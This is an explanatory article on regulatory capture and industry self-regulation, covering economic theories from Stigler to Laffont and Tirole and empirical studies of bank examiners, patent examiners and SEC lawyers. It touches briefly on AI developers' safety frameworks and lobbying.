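# Regulatory capture and the limits of industry self-regulation, from the 2008 financial crisis to AI

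## What are self-regulation and regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture is the bending of public rules to serve the industry they govern, at the public's expense. In self-regulation, an industry or a single firm writes and enforces its own rules. Scholars began writing about captured agencies in the 1950s, and American railway regulation was an early subject. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) describe how accusations of capture returned after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when commentators on the left and the right blamed captured agencies for the collapse. The accusations have since returned over artificial intelligence, because AI companies write many of their own safety rules and also lobby over the public ones.

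### From a firm's own rules to direct regulation

Self-regulation, in the strict sense, means rules that an industry or firm writes and enforces for itself, with no public authority able to compel compliance. Many writers use the word more loosely. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a review of 23 consumer-protection schemes, also counts schemes that firms must join by law and schemes that firms run jointly with government. Cetina-Presuel, in *Self-Regulation in the Press, the Media, and Digital Platforms*, describes a continuum from purely voluntary measures to ones that public and private bodies share. Schemes do fall along such a continuum, but the strict sense is more useful for judging whether self-regulation works, because it separates schemes by whether anyone outside the industry can make a firm comply.

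Five arrangements cover most of the range:

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who can punish a breach | Can a firm leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own rules | The firm | Only the firm | Yes, by rewriting or dropping them |
| Industry code | A trade association or group of firms | The association, through bad publicity, loss of a seal or expulsion | Yes, and it need never join |
| Voluntary supervision | A public body | The public body, while the firm stays in | Yes |
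| Supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) | An industry-funded body, with a public agency's approval | The body, with the agency behind it | Only by leaving the business |
| Direct regulation | A legislature and a public agency | The agency and the courts | Only by leaving the business or moving to another regulator |

The safety frameworks of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, began as rules the companies set for themselves. In a safety framework, a developer publishes which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 was an early example. A developer can rewrite its own framework unless a statute restricts it from doing so.

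An industry code adds other firms' disapproval, which may or may not have much effect. The US National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews advertisements, can only recommend changes. Its leverage comes from being able to refer advertisers who ignore its recommendations to the Federal Trade Commission, a public agency with legal powers. The OECD review describes a similar case from telephony. In 2010 the US communications regulator proposed a rule against "bill shock", the unexpectedly large phone bill. The wireless trade association revised its own code instead, and the regulator put its rule on hold while reserving the right to act if companies did not comply. The code is formally self-regulation, but because the regulator could still act, it would be a mistake to credit the code alone with whatever it achieved.

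Voluntary supervision is much less like regulation than it looks, because firms can leave it. From 2004 to 2008 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ran a voluntary programme for the largest investment banks. The SEC set the requirements and examined the firms, but a bank that disliked the result could withdraw. Each time a voluntary supervisor gets stricter, it has to consider whether the firm will leave.

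Firms cannot simply opt out of a supervised SRO. The standard example is FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. The OECD found that compulsion was especially common in finance, where governments can make membership of a scheme a condition of an operating licence. Canada's banks already had to use an outside body to handle complaints, but until 2013 no public authority set standards for those bodies or monitored them. Since then, each bank has had to belong to an approved body.

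Even direct regulation leaves a gap, because some firms can choose their regulator even though they cannot opt out of regulation. Carpenter and Moss note that banks sometimes choose their markets or legal form so as to fall under the least rigorous regulator available.

### A two-part test for capture

Definitions of capture differ mainly in how broad they are. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the economics literature, offers a broad definition, under which capture is the process by which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). Under this definition, every successful lobbying campaign would count as capture, including the ones that did some good.

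Carpenter and Moss use one of the stricter definitions of regulatory capture. It requires that the industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turn regulation away from the public interest and toward its own.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), a study of industry influence on American AI policy, settle in between, adapting definitions by Carpenter, Dal Bó and Wren-Lewis. Their test has two parts:

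1. a policy outcome goes against the public interest, and
2. industry influence on policymakers produced that outcome.

As worded, the test does not require bribery or bad faith, and a single bad rule can meet it. This matters when influence works through friendship, status or a shared outlook, because a regulator may come to share the industry's view without anyone having planned it. Carpenter and Moss would not call that capture unless the firms had deliberately tried to shape the regulator's thinking.

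The test excludes many policies that harm the public. Suppose a central bank misreads the economy, holds interest rates too low and feeds a housing bubble. If no bank lobbied for the low rates, the policy is a mistake rather than capture, even though the public suffers.

Lobbying that fails is not capture either. Federal rules had long kept competitors off American trucking companies' routes. The companies fought to keep those rules but lost around 1980. Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the Carpenter and Moss volume, cites a consensus that the public gained from the cheaper trucking that followed.

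The third exclusion is expert advice that improves a rule. In 1976 the American toy industry's trade association developed what the OECD calls the world's first toy safety standard. A committee that includes consumer organisations, medical experts and government representatives now revises it, and by 2012 the US product-safety regulator had made it mandatory. The industry more or less wrote the law that governs it, but this is not capture if children are safer as a result. Wei and colleagues even call some industry participation desirable, since companies often know things about their products that officials do not.

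A claim of capture needs evidence that the industry influenced regulation, which accusers often fail to provide. Showing that an industry benefits from a rule is not enough. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's point that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Showing a motive is not enough either, because nearly every regulated firm has one.

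A plausible account of regulatory capture can be wrong. In 1927, the Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, which the economist Thomas Hazlett later treated as a textbook case of incumbents shutting out competition. As Wallach recounts, David Moss and Jonathan Decker checked the historical record and found that engineers had feared interference, manufacturers had feared that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs had objected to losing frequencies. They also found that the broadcasters were split, and that some were among the strongest supporters of expansion.

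### Rules that are too weak and rules that keep rivals out

Capture can push policy in two opposite directions. In entry-barrier capture, established firms obtain rules that keep competitors out. In weak-rule capture, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive" capture, an industry gets rules or enforcement that are too lax, or none at all.

The older literature was mostly about entry barriers. Its founding text, a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler, argued that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. The usual American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which for decades decided which airlines could fly which routes. A more recent possible example is Philip Morris, which in the 2000s lobbied aggressively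 *for* regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Wallach thinks it easy to read this as a market leader making it harder for upstarts to compete.

Weak-rule capture is harder to see because the evidence is often something a regulator did not do. It can also happen through decisions about jurisdiction. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the lenders they supervised. Carpenter and Moss list this among recent cases where regulation was clearly weakened and capture was at least plausible. They also suggest a reason to expect more weak-rule capture: every firm in an industry can unite behind lower costs, whereas an entry barrier helps some firms and hurts others.

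A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do. These companies then avoid any new expense, while their competitors have to pay to meet the same standard.

Confusing the two directions of capture leads to bad remedies. Abolishing a licensing requirement may be the right answer when incumbents use it to keep out competitors, but abolishing a safety rule that an industry has spent years weakening removes whatever protection is left.

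The amount of damage matters as well as the direction. Suppose a rule would be worth $10 billion a year to the public, net of its costs, and lobbying cuts this to $4 billion. The industry has captured the rule, but the public is still $4 billion a year better off with it than without it. Scrapping the rule is better than keeping it only if its net value falls below zero, and even then a better rule might beat both options. Carpenter and Moss believe that most real capture is mild, so they object to treating any sign of it as an argument for deregulation.

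### Who decides what the public interest is?

The harm condition is the harder one to apply, because it requires a view of what policy *should* have been. In 17 interviews, Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts what regulation in the public interest ought to achieve, and the answers included 14 distinct goals, among them preventing harm, innovation, privacy and competitiveness. The same light-touch AI law can look like good policy to someone who cares most about innovation and like capture to someone who cares most about preventing harm.

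One possible test for capture, which Carpenter suggests in ProMarket, uses statutes. Under this test, capture is a departure, in the industry's favour, from the purpose of a law that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld if challenged. This works fairly well for agencies, but it cannot detect capture of the legislature, and Stigler's own leading examples, limits on truck weights and occupational licensing, were mostly the work of legislatures. The test is also of little use where no statute exists yet.

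Cost-benefit analysis avoids that problem, but analysts must still decide how much weight to give a rare catastrophe against a steady economic gain. And, as Carpenter says, finding that a rule is inefficient does not show that an industry made it so.

Reasonable people can disagree sharply about whether an agency has been captured, as the case of the Minerals Management Service shows. The agency oversaw American offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Investigators documented bribery and excessive gifts, and it seemed obvious that the agency had been captured. But Christopher Carrigan, in a chapter that Wallach summarises, argues that it put energy production first because the public broadly supported doing so. On this account, the agency was carrying out its mandate, with terrible results. Nobody disputes the gifts, only whether they or the voters explain the policy.

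Wallach argues that, in practice, an accusation of capture lets the accuser avoid showing that a policy is bad, since anyone who defends it can be dismissed as a tool of special interests. He has a point, and it applies to everyone who alleges capture, including companies that do so when a rival supports regulation. Carpenter and Moss ask that anyone alleging capture first state a model of the public interest specific enough for others to prove it wrong. Few allegations meet that standard. The two editors think the case of the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to a complete demonstration, but even there they find proof of the industry's role elusive.

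The concept is still useful, but "captured" is a conclusion, so anyone who uses the word should give both a benchmark and a causal explanation.

### Four terms from finance

A *mortgage-backed security* turns home loans into something investors can trade. A bank lends to home buyers and sells the loans to a firm that pools thousands of them. That firm sells investors claims on the borrowers' monthly payments. The bank gets its money back as soon as it sells the loans, and often loses nothing if a borrower later defaults. Mortgage-backed securities are a type of asset-backed security, which the US Treasury's *Glossary* (2011) defines as debt that draws its payments from specific financial assets.

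The glossary of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crash for Congress, defines *capital* as what a firm owns minus what it owes. This is the owners' stake, and it absorbs losses before the lenders do.

*Leverage* is assets divided by capital. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that by 2007 the five major American investment banks had, by one measure, ratios as high as 40 to 1. A firm at that level finances every $40 of assets with $39 of borrowed money and $1 of capital. If the assets lose 2.5% of their value, they are worth only the $39 the firm owes, and the capital is gone. At 10 to 1, the assets would have to lose 10% of their value to wipe out the capital.

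Leverage is attractive because it multiplies gains too. A 1% rise in the assets earns the owners 40% on their capital, before interest. But a 1% fall leaves $39.60 of assets and $0.60 of capital, which raises leverage to 66 to 1. To get back to 40 to 1 without raising new capital, the firm would have to sell $15.60 of assets, about 39% of what it holds, probably while other firms are selling as well.

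A *derivative* is a contract whose value depends on the price or performance of something else. An *over-the-counter derivative* is one that two parties agree privately instead of trading on an exchange, so outsiders may not know who owes what to whom. In a credit default swap, which became the most notorious example, the seller collects a regular fee and promises to pay if the borrower defaults on a particular debt. According to the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, financial institutions sold these swaps to insure investors against losses on mortgage securities whose risks few people understood well.

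## Why would a regulator come to serve the industry it regulates?

Regulators have legal powers, a public mandate and usually no share in the industry's profits, so it is not obvious why they would take its side. Scholars' explanations differ mainly in their assumptions about what officials want and how much anyone else is watching.

### Agencies that grow old

Altshuler traces the idea of captured agencies to political scientists of the 1950s, some two decades before economists offered their own explanation. The best known of these political scientists is Marver Bernstein, whose *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) gave agencies a life cycle with four stages:

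1. *Gestation.* A grievance builds, sometimes for decades, until reformers win a statute.
2. *Youth.* The new agency is zealous but inexperienced, and the firms have better lawyers. The public assumes the law has solved the problem and stops paying attention.
3. *Maturity.* The agency has lost its allies in Congress. It avoids fights and relies on precedent.
4. *Old age.* The agency protects the industry, until a scandal starts the cycle again.

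Bernstein assumes that the public's attention is temporary, that the industry's is permanent, and that an agency needs political support from somewhere, none of which requires corruption.

Richard Olney, a railway lawyer, expected something similar in 1892. He advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. The older such a commission gets, Olney wrote, the more it will take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss report that this letter inspired Bernstein and has repeatedly been cited as evidence of capture. But it is only a prediction by a lawyer with an interest in the matter, and it does not show what the commission later did.

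The life cycle also fits some agencies badly. Stigler pointed out in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes, had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The board seems to have had no early crusading phase, so ageing cannot explain why it kept newcomers out.

### Who pays for the lobbyist?

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why an industry stays interested in its regulation after the public loses interest. Olson assumed that people weigh what they personally stand to gain and lose, and that everyone in a group benefits from a favourable rule whether or not they helped to win it. Each member therefore has a reason to free-ride, leaving the effort to others. That reason is weakest in small groups whose members each have a lot at stake.

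Suppose a proposed rule would move $2 billion a year from 200 million people to five firms. Each person would lose $10 a year, and each firm would gain $400 million. If a lobbying campaign costs $5 million, any one of the firms would be willing to pay for all of it. Counting only one year's gain, that firm could expect to come out ahead if the campaign raised the rule's chance of passing by more than 1.25 percentage points.

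An equally large campaign against the rule would cost each member of the public 2.5 cents, less than it would cost to collect the money. More realistically, if 500,000 people funded the campaign, each would have to give $10, everything they stood to lose that year. No single $10 would noticeably change the outcome, and people who gave nothing would benefit just as much from a victory. For most people, even an hour of reading about the rule isn't worthwhile. So the public may fail to spend $5 million to save $2 billion, even though nobody has misjudged their own interests.

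The number of firms matters too. If 5,000 firms shared the same $2 billion, each would gain $400,000 and none would fund the campaign alone. Olson argued that such an industry could still lobby through trade associations, which attract members by selling them useful services and lobby on the side. Stigler noted in 1971 that nobody had tested this idea. He suggested that in very large industries, such as farming, a political party may do the organising.

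### Regulation as something an industry buys

Stigler added that political parties have a reason to sell industries the regulation they want. The state can coerce people, which no private firm may do, and industries would like to use that power. Parties need votes and money, which industries can offer in return. Voters know little about most policies, for the reasons Olson gave, so few are likely to object. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and that it operates mainly for the industry's benefit.

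He listed four favours that an industry may seek:

- direct subsidies
- control over the entry of new competitors
- measures that hold back substitutes or promote complementary products (butter producers would like less margarine and more bread)
- price-fixing

The drawback of a cash subsidy is that it attracts new firms, which then take a share of it. Stigler used this to explain why American oil refiners had import quotas instead. He put the cost of the quotas to consumers at $5 billion a year or more, and thought $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry, but the refiners would have had to share the cash with every new entrant.

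Stigler's best evidence comes from trucking. The number of federally licensed carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, even though they hauled far more freight. Stigler also studied the weight limits that states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were trying to hold off competition from trucks. He expected states to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where rail journeys were long (trucks competed mainly on short hauls) and where the roads were good. All three predictions held, and the three factors together accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck serving one railway station could carry 14,000 pounds, but a truck serving two or more, and so competing with the railway, could carry only 7,000. Road damage is unlikely to explain the lower limit, since it doesn't depend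 on how many stations a truck serves.

Stigler's other test, of whether larger and more urban occupations obtained licensing laws earlier, was much weaker. Across 11 occupations, only nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, and he admitted that the results were not robust. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, called the economists' version of capture theory the most promising one available, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the evidence. A retrospective in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the faults of Stigler's article, and gives as the main example his claim that industries acquire regulation as a rule. That criticism seems right, because the trucking results suggest that railways and farmers shaped some rules but don't show that industries usually acquire regulation.

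Stigler thought that criticising the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring railways made as little sense as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. If commissioners respond to political support, the way to change their behaviour is to change who supports them and what they are rewarded for.

### Why the industry rarely gets everything

In Stigler's model, regulation is more or less an auction with one winner. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, kept the self-interested politician but paid more attention to the losers. His politician wants the largest possible majority. Raising the price wins support from the industry by increasing its profits, but loses support among customers. The politician therefore sets the price where the support gained from one more dollar of industry profit equals the support lost from the price increase needed to produce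 it.

The price a perfect cartel would choose cannot meet this condition if customers object at all to higher prices. Profit peaks at that price, so a small price cut costs the industry almost nothing and benefits every customer.

Suppose a product costs $20 to make. Customers buy 40 million units at $60, and one million more for each dollar off the price. A cartel would charge $60 and make $1.6 billion in profit. Cutting the price to $59 would cost the industry $1 million and save customers just over $40 million, so a politician would refuse the cut only if they valued a dollar for the industry far more than a dollar for customers. Now suppose a dollar for the industry brings three times as much political support as a dollar for customers. The politician would cut the price to $52.

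This is why Peltzman's theory predicts partial capture. But partial capture can be nearly complete. At $52 the industry still earns $1,536 million, or 96% of the cartel's profit. Peltzman acknowledged that his basic result does not show whether the regulated price differs more than trivially from the cartel price or the competitive one.

The theory is more informative about who shares the gains and when. A politician can subsidise the price for some customers at the expense of others, and can also favour some producers over others. The oil import quotas, for example, favoured small refiners. According to Stigler, the smallest received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest only 3.8%. Peltzman also predicted that regulation would favour producers more in depressions and consumers more in booms. He conceded that his model did not explain why governments had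 left so many competitive retail and manufacturing markets unregulated.

### When the regulator knows something the legislature does not

Stigler and Peltzman said little about the difference between a regulator and the politicians above it. Laffont and Tirole made it central in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988; journal version 1991). Their model has a firm, an agency and Congress, and capture means that the agency hides information from Congress.

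The firm is a monopoly whose costs Congress covers. It knows whether it is efficient, but Congress sees only the bill and cannot tell whether a high bill reflects a hard job or a lack of effort. An efficient firm can therefore pose as an inefficient one and collect extra profit for less work. The agency investigates and sometimes finds proof that the firm is efficient. It can then show Congress the proof or claim to have found nothing, but it cannot invent proof.

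If the agency reports what it found, the firm loses its extra profit, so the firm would pay up to that amount for silence. Hidden favours are an inefficient way to pay, though. A bribe carries legal risk, and lavish entertainment may be worth less to an official than it costs the firm. Laffont and Tirole therefore assume that $1 of benefit to the agency costs the firm $(1 + λ), where λ (lambda) measures the waste. Honesty pays if:

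**reward for honesty ≥ firm's gain from concealment ÷ (1 + λ)**

The reward is whatever the agency receives for producing proof, over and above what it gets for reporting nothing.

Suppose concealment is worth $100 million to the firm and λ is 1, so that each dollar of favours costs the firm $2. The firm can then give the regulator at most $50 million of benefit, so Congress must offer a reward of at least $50 million for telling the truth. If tougher ethics laws raise λ to 4, the minimum reward falls to $20 million. If the firm finds a cheaper way to return favours and λ falls to 0.25, the minimum rises to $80 million. Offering the regulator a future job may be a cheaper way. De Chiara and Schwarz find in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (2023) that a firm may prefer job offers to bribes because everyone can see that the firm rewards lenient regulators.

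No legislature is likely to pay an agency $50 million for one honest report. But Congress can also reduce the firm's gain from posing as inefficient by reimbursing more of its actual costs and letting it keep less of any savings. If that gain falls from $100 million to $40 million, the necessary reward at λ = 1 falls from $50 million to $20 million. The drawback is that a firm with genuinely high costs then has less reason to reduce them. The public therefore pays for the possibility of capture even if nobody takes a bribe, which is why Laffont and Tirole describe actual attempts at capture as only the tip of the iceberg.

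Their model also contradicts the idea that regulation goes to the highest bidder. All the agency has to sell is silence. Customers who want low prices would like the truth to come out, so they have nothing to buy, however well organised they are. An environmental group that wants lower output may find itself on the same side as a polluting monopoly, because both do better when Congress knows less about the firm's costs. (This depends on Congress being unable to shut the firm down.)

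The model makes two optimistic assumptions. The first is that Congress serves the public, which Laffont and Tirole themselves call an oversimplification. If the firm has captured Congress too, the condition does not help. The second is that the agency can find proof without the firm's cooperation. In finance, however, regulators need constant contact with firms just to keep up with the market, according to Pagliari (2012) in *Making Good Financial Regulation*. Carpenter and Moss add that the book in which Laffont and Tirole later developed the theory does not test it empirically.

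### Airlines and trucking

If industries acquire regulation and profit from it, it is hard to explain why Congress opened the American airline industry to competition in 1978 and trucking in 1980. Most of the large airlines initially opposed the change, and trucking companies and their drivers' union, the Teamsters, fought it hard. They were organised and had a lot at stake, while the gains were spread across millions of passengers and shoppers. In *The mismanagement of air transport*, Kroszner and Hahn (1989) wrote that annual savings from airline deregulation alone might exceed $15 billion.

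Air freight, which Congress deregulated first, is the easy case to explain. *Deregulating Transportation* (*Regulation*, 1978) reported that the specialist freight carriers, including Federal Express, all supported the bill. The major airlines, for which freight was a sideline, opposed it only mildly. Organised labour was generally hostile to airline deregulation, but within the industry a small group of firms wanted the change and faced no determined opponent, which is consistent with Olson's theory of collective action.

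The deregulation of passenger airlines and trucking is harder to explain. One defence of the economic theory is that regulation wastes part of what it transfers. With fares fixed, airlines competed for passengers by adding flights, many of them half empty, until they had little extra profit left to defend. This is plausible for airlines but less so for trucking, where a federal operating licence could still sell for a high price in the late 1970s, presumably because the closed market was still profitable. Baily (1989), summarising a later paper by Peltzman, also names trucking as an industry in which regulation had raised prices. The theory can accommodate deregulation by adding that the public's losses sometimes grow large enough to matter, but it then risks explaining any outcome after the fact without being able to predict it.

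Other accounts give more credit to people and ideas. McDonnell, in *What caused airline deregulation*, summarises the account of Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, who accepted that industry had captured the agencies. They held that members of Congress used public hearings to expose the agencies' protectionism, economists supplied the analysis, and reformers such as Alfred Kahn took over the agencies. Noll (1999), in *The Economics and Politics of the Slowdown in Regulatory Reform*, likewise says that the reforms of the late 1970s rested largely on economic research.

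The political scientist James Q. Wilson offered a way to combine these accounts in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He sorted policies by whether their benefits and costs fall on a few people or on many:

| | A few people pay | Many people pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people gain** | Interest-group politics: unions against employers over labour law | Client politics: a licence that keeps competitors out |
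| **Many people gain** | Entrepreneurial politics: car safety rules | Majoritarian politics: Social Security |

Capture is most likely in client politics, where Olson's logic applies fully. In entrepreneurial politics, the same logic implies that the public will lose unless someone organises on its behalf. A senator may do so for the publicity, or a campaigner out of conviction. Senator Edward Kennedy played this role in airline deregulation, and his subcommittee held hearings on the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1975. Carpenter and Moss quote a Justice Department official who testified there that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion in favour of the companies they regulated.

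Wilson's scheme shows where capture is likely, but it cannot predict when an entrepreneur will appear. The type of politics can also change after a law passes. Car safety rules may start with a famous campaigner and front-page stories, but ten years later, car company employees may be the only people at a meeting about a technical amendment. Bernstein's account of how an agency ages looks much like this shift from entrepreneurial to client politics.

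### What would prove capture?

All these theories supply a motive for capture, and some scholars have treated a motive and a beneficiary as enough to prove it. Carpenter and Moss trace this reasoning to Stigler, who argued in 1975 that researchers should infer a policy's intended effects from its actual ones. They criticise the economist W. Kip Viscusi for reasoning this way about limits on cotton dust in factories. Viscusi observed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the limits once they had complied, and presumed that the firms now valued the rules as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the firms could have stopped asking because of inertia, the difficulty of changing any American policy, or broad public support for the limits.

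Heavy costs for small firms do not prove regulatory capture. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010. The act was meant to make banks safer, but its compliance costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. Large banks may have gained, but this does not show that they designed the law for that purpose.

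Carpenter and Moss propose that anyone who alleges capture should:

1. offer an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong,
2. show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and
3. show that the industry acted with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

The Texas truck limits show how hard these conditions are to meet. Preventing road damage is a reasonable public goal, and halving a truck's load because it serves a second railway station does nothing to prevent it, so the first two conditions seem to be met. On the third, Stigler called the railways' participation incontrovertible, but his evidence was the rule's own terms, whereas a historian would want letters, payments or testimony.

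This standard is stricter than the two-part test of harm and influence because it requires intent. Carpenter and Moss accept that it may miss real cases, but they think false accusations are currently the more common error. That may be true of published claims about capture. But if Laffont and Tirole are right that captured agencies work by keeping quiet, the most successful cases will leave the least evidence, and a standard that depends on documents will tend to miss them.

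## How does industry influence reach regulators when no one is bribed?

Industry can influence regulators' decisions without leaving a trail of letters or payments. Researchers have looked for such influence in bank ratings, patents, court cases and the wording of rules, usually by checking whether regulators treat similar cases differently.

### Two examiners at the same bank

American bank examiners review a bank's loans, meet its managers and give it a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The rating affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it can merge or open branches. Agencies' average ratings reveal little about how lenient they are, because banks can choose their regulator and a weak bank may look for a lenient one.

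*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by using a 1994 law. Under the rules that followed it, state and federal examiners take turns visiting most state-chartered banks, with a visit every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. The federal examiners come from either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

The timetable allows a causal reading because it does not depend on how a bank is doing. A federal examiner is therefore no more likely than a state one to arrive in a bad year. Agarwal and colleagues also compared each bank only with itself. Over many rotations, both kinds of examiner see the same banks in the same condition on average, so if one kind gives worse scores, the difference comes from the examiners.

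Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades in bank ratings but only 45% of the upgrades. Agarwal and colleagues found the widest gap between federal and state examiners in the score for management, where examiners have the most discretion. Scores tended to worsen at federal visits and partly recover at state ones. Under federal examiners, banks reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits, but their lending grew at the same rate, so the tougher scores don't seem to have restricted credit in the short run.

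States with a wider gap between federal and state examiners' scores had more bank failures. For an individual bank, a one-standard-deviation increase in the past gap went with a 40% higher likelihood of later becoming a "problem bank", one with a score of 4 or 5. These are correlations, since nobody assigned lenient supervisors to states at random. But they count against the possibility that federal examiners were too harsh, and against the idea that state examiners gave better scores because they knew the local banks better.

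The study is much weaker as evidence of capture. State examiners were most lenient when the local economy was doing badly, and a one-standard-deviation rise in unemployment widened the gap by around 50%. They were also more lenient in states that spent less of their budget on training. A supervisor who goes easy on a bank to protect local jobs may well harm the public, but no bank needs to have asked for it, so the second part of the capture test fails. State examiners were also softer on larger banks, which pay higher fees and can more easily move to another regulator. But larger banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, so this result does little to distinguish capture from other explanations.

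The rotation also leaves out the banks that mattered most in 2008. It covers only banks that scored 1 or 2 at their last examination, and members of the Federal Reserve System qualify only if they have less than $10 billion in assets.

### Favours for a future employer

The revolving door worries people most. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* cites Shive and Forster's finding that 31% of 994 publicly traded financial firms had at least one director or senior executive who had worked for a financial regulator. An official who hopes for such a job has a reason not to annoy the firms that might offer it.

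The best evidence that officials act on this reason comes from patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched more than a million American patent applications to the examiners who decided them, and then to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners have a lot of freedom because their busy supervisors mostly approve their decisions with little scrutiny. They know which law firm filed each application because the firm's name is on the cover sheet of every letter they send. The patent office assigns applications within a specialist unit more or less at random, so an examiner can't choose the easy ones from a favoured firm.

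Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. In the strictest test, which compares how each examiner treated different firms, the difference was about 8.5 percentage points. The patents were also broader. Examiners usually make applicants add about 65 words of qualifying language to the shortest claim, which narrows what the patent covers, but future employers had to add 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words.

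There is an innocent explanation. Perhaps examiners came to admire certain firms' work, and so granted their patents and later applied to them for jobs. Several results make this unlikely:

- Examiners also favoured *other* firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, by about 5 percentage points.
- The favouritism grew when jobs were plentiful, from 7.4 points in years of weak job growth to 16 in years of strong growth.
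- Examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old college, where they were more likely to look for work. Examiners who stayed at the patent office did not.
- Patents granted to future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, so the examiners weren't simply spotting better inventions.

Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern in the data as an explicit deal.

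### Tougher lawyers and safer banks

Most studies of financial regulators suggest the opposite. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases over misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. If those who left had been currying favour, their cases should have ended more leniently than their colleagues' cases.

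SEC lawyers who left for law firms had won outcomes at least as harsh as those won by lawyers who stayed, and larger damages in cases where damages were awarded. The difference was clearest for those who joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC. Lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for SEC work had won 28% more in damages than those who joined a firm with a middling amount. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to lead to criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to name the chief executive as a defendant. However, deHaan and colleagues found weaker results on some measures for lawyers based in Washington and for those who joined firms with many SEC alumni, the groups for whom one would expect contacts to matter most.

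Zheng's *The Revolving Door* describes the "human-capital" theory that scholars have built on results like these, which holds that officials are tough in order to show prospective employers how good they are. The results may also arise because better lawyers both win bigger cases and get more job offers. deHaan and colleagues tried to control for ability, and added that either way the SEC got tougher results from the people who left.

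For *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) collected 34,064 online CVs of people who had worked for a bank regulator. They found that more regulators moved to the private sector when enforcement was strict, the opposite of what would be expected if they were trading leniency for jobs. Lucca and colleagues call their test somewhat naive, since it tracks whole agencies and could miss favours by individuals. They also suggest that the pattern may arise because officials benefit from complicated rules, which make banks willing to pay for someone who understands them.

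Shive and Forster (2017) found in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* that in the quarter after a financial firm hired a former regulator, its firm-specific share-price volatility was lower by about 7.5% of its average level, and it borrowed less relative to its capital. Neither change followed when the recruit came from an agency that did not regulate the firm. Firms that had already decided to become safer may have hired ex-regulators to help, so the hires may not have caused the changes. Fines and other public enforcement barely fell in the two years before and after a hire, so Shive and Forster conclude only that any exchange of favours is not flagrant.

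### How both sets of findings can be true

The patent study and the SEC study measure different things. Suppose an examiner decides 400 applications, 10 of which come from the firm that later hires them. A grant rate 8.5 points higher on those 10 produces less than one extra patent and raises the examiner's overall grant rate by about 0.2 points. A comparison of overall grant rates across examiners would miss so small a difference. An examiner can therefore be excellent at the job in general and still be lenient toward one firm. Tabakovic and Wollmann found some evidence of this pattern. Patents from examiners who later left received 6% to 9% more citations than those of their colleagues, except where a future or prospective employer was involved.

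The employers also want different things. A patent firm earns its fees by getting patents granted. A firm that defends companies against the SEC needs people who know how the SEC builds a hard case, and tough enforcement may bring it more clients. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) likewise notes that research conclusions about the revolving door vary by agency.

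Visibility probably matters as well. A weak settlement with a large company is more likely to reach the newspapers than one generous patent among thousands. An SEC lawyer who wanted to do a company a favour would do better to prevent a case from being filed, and the SEC study covers only filed cases. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, made this point in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts S.E.C*. His group had found that current and former SEC staff were in contact long before an investigation reached litigation. Laffont and Tirole's model raises the same difficulty, because the only favour the agency can offer in it is to withhold what it knows.

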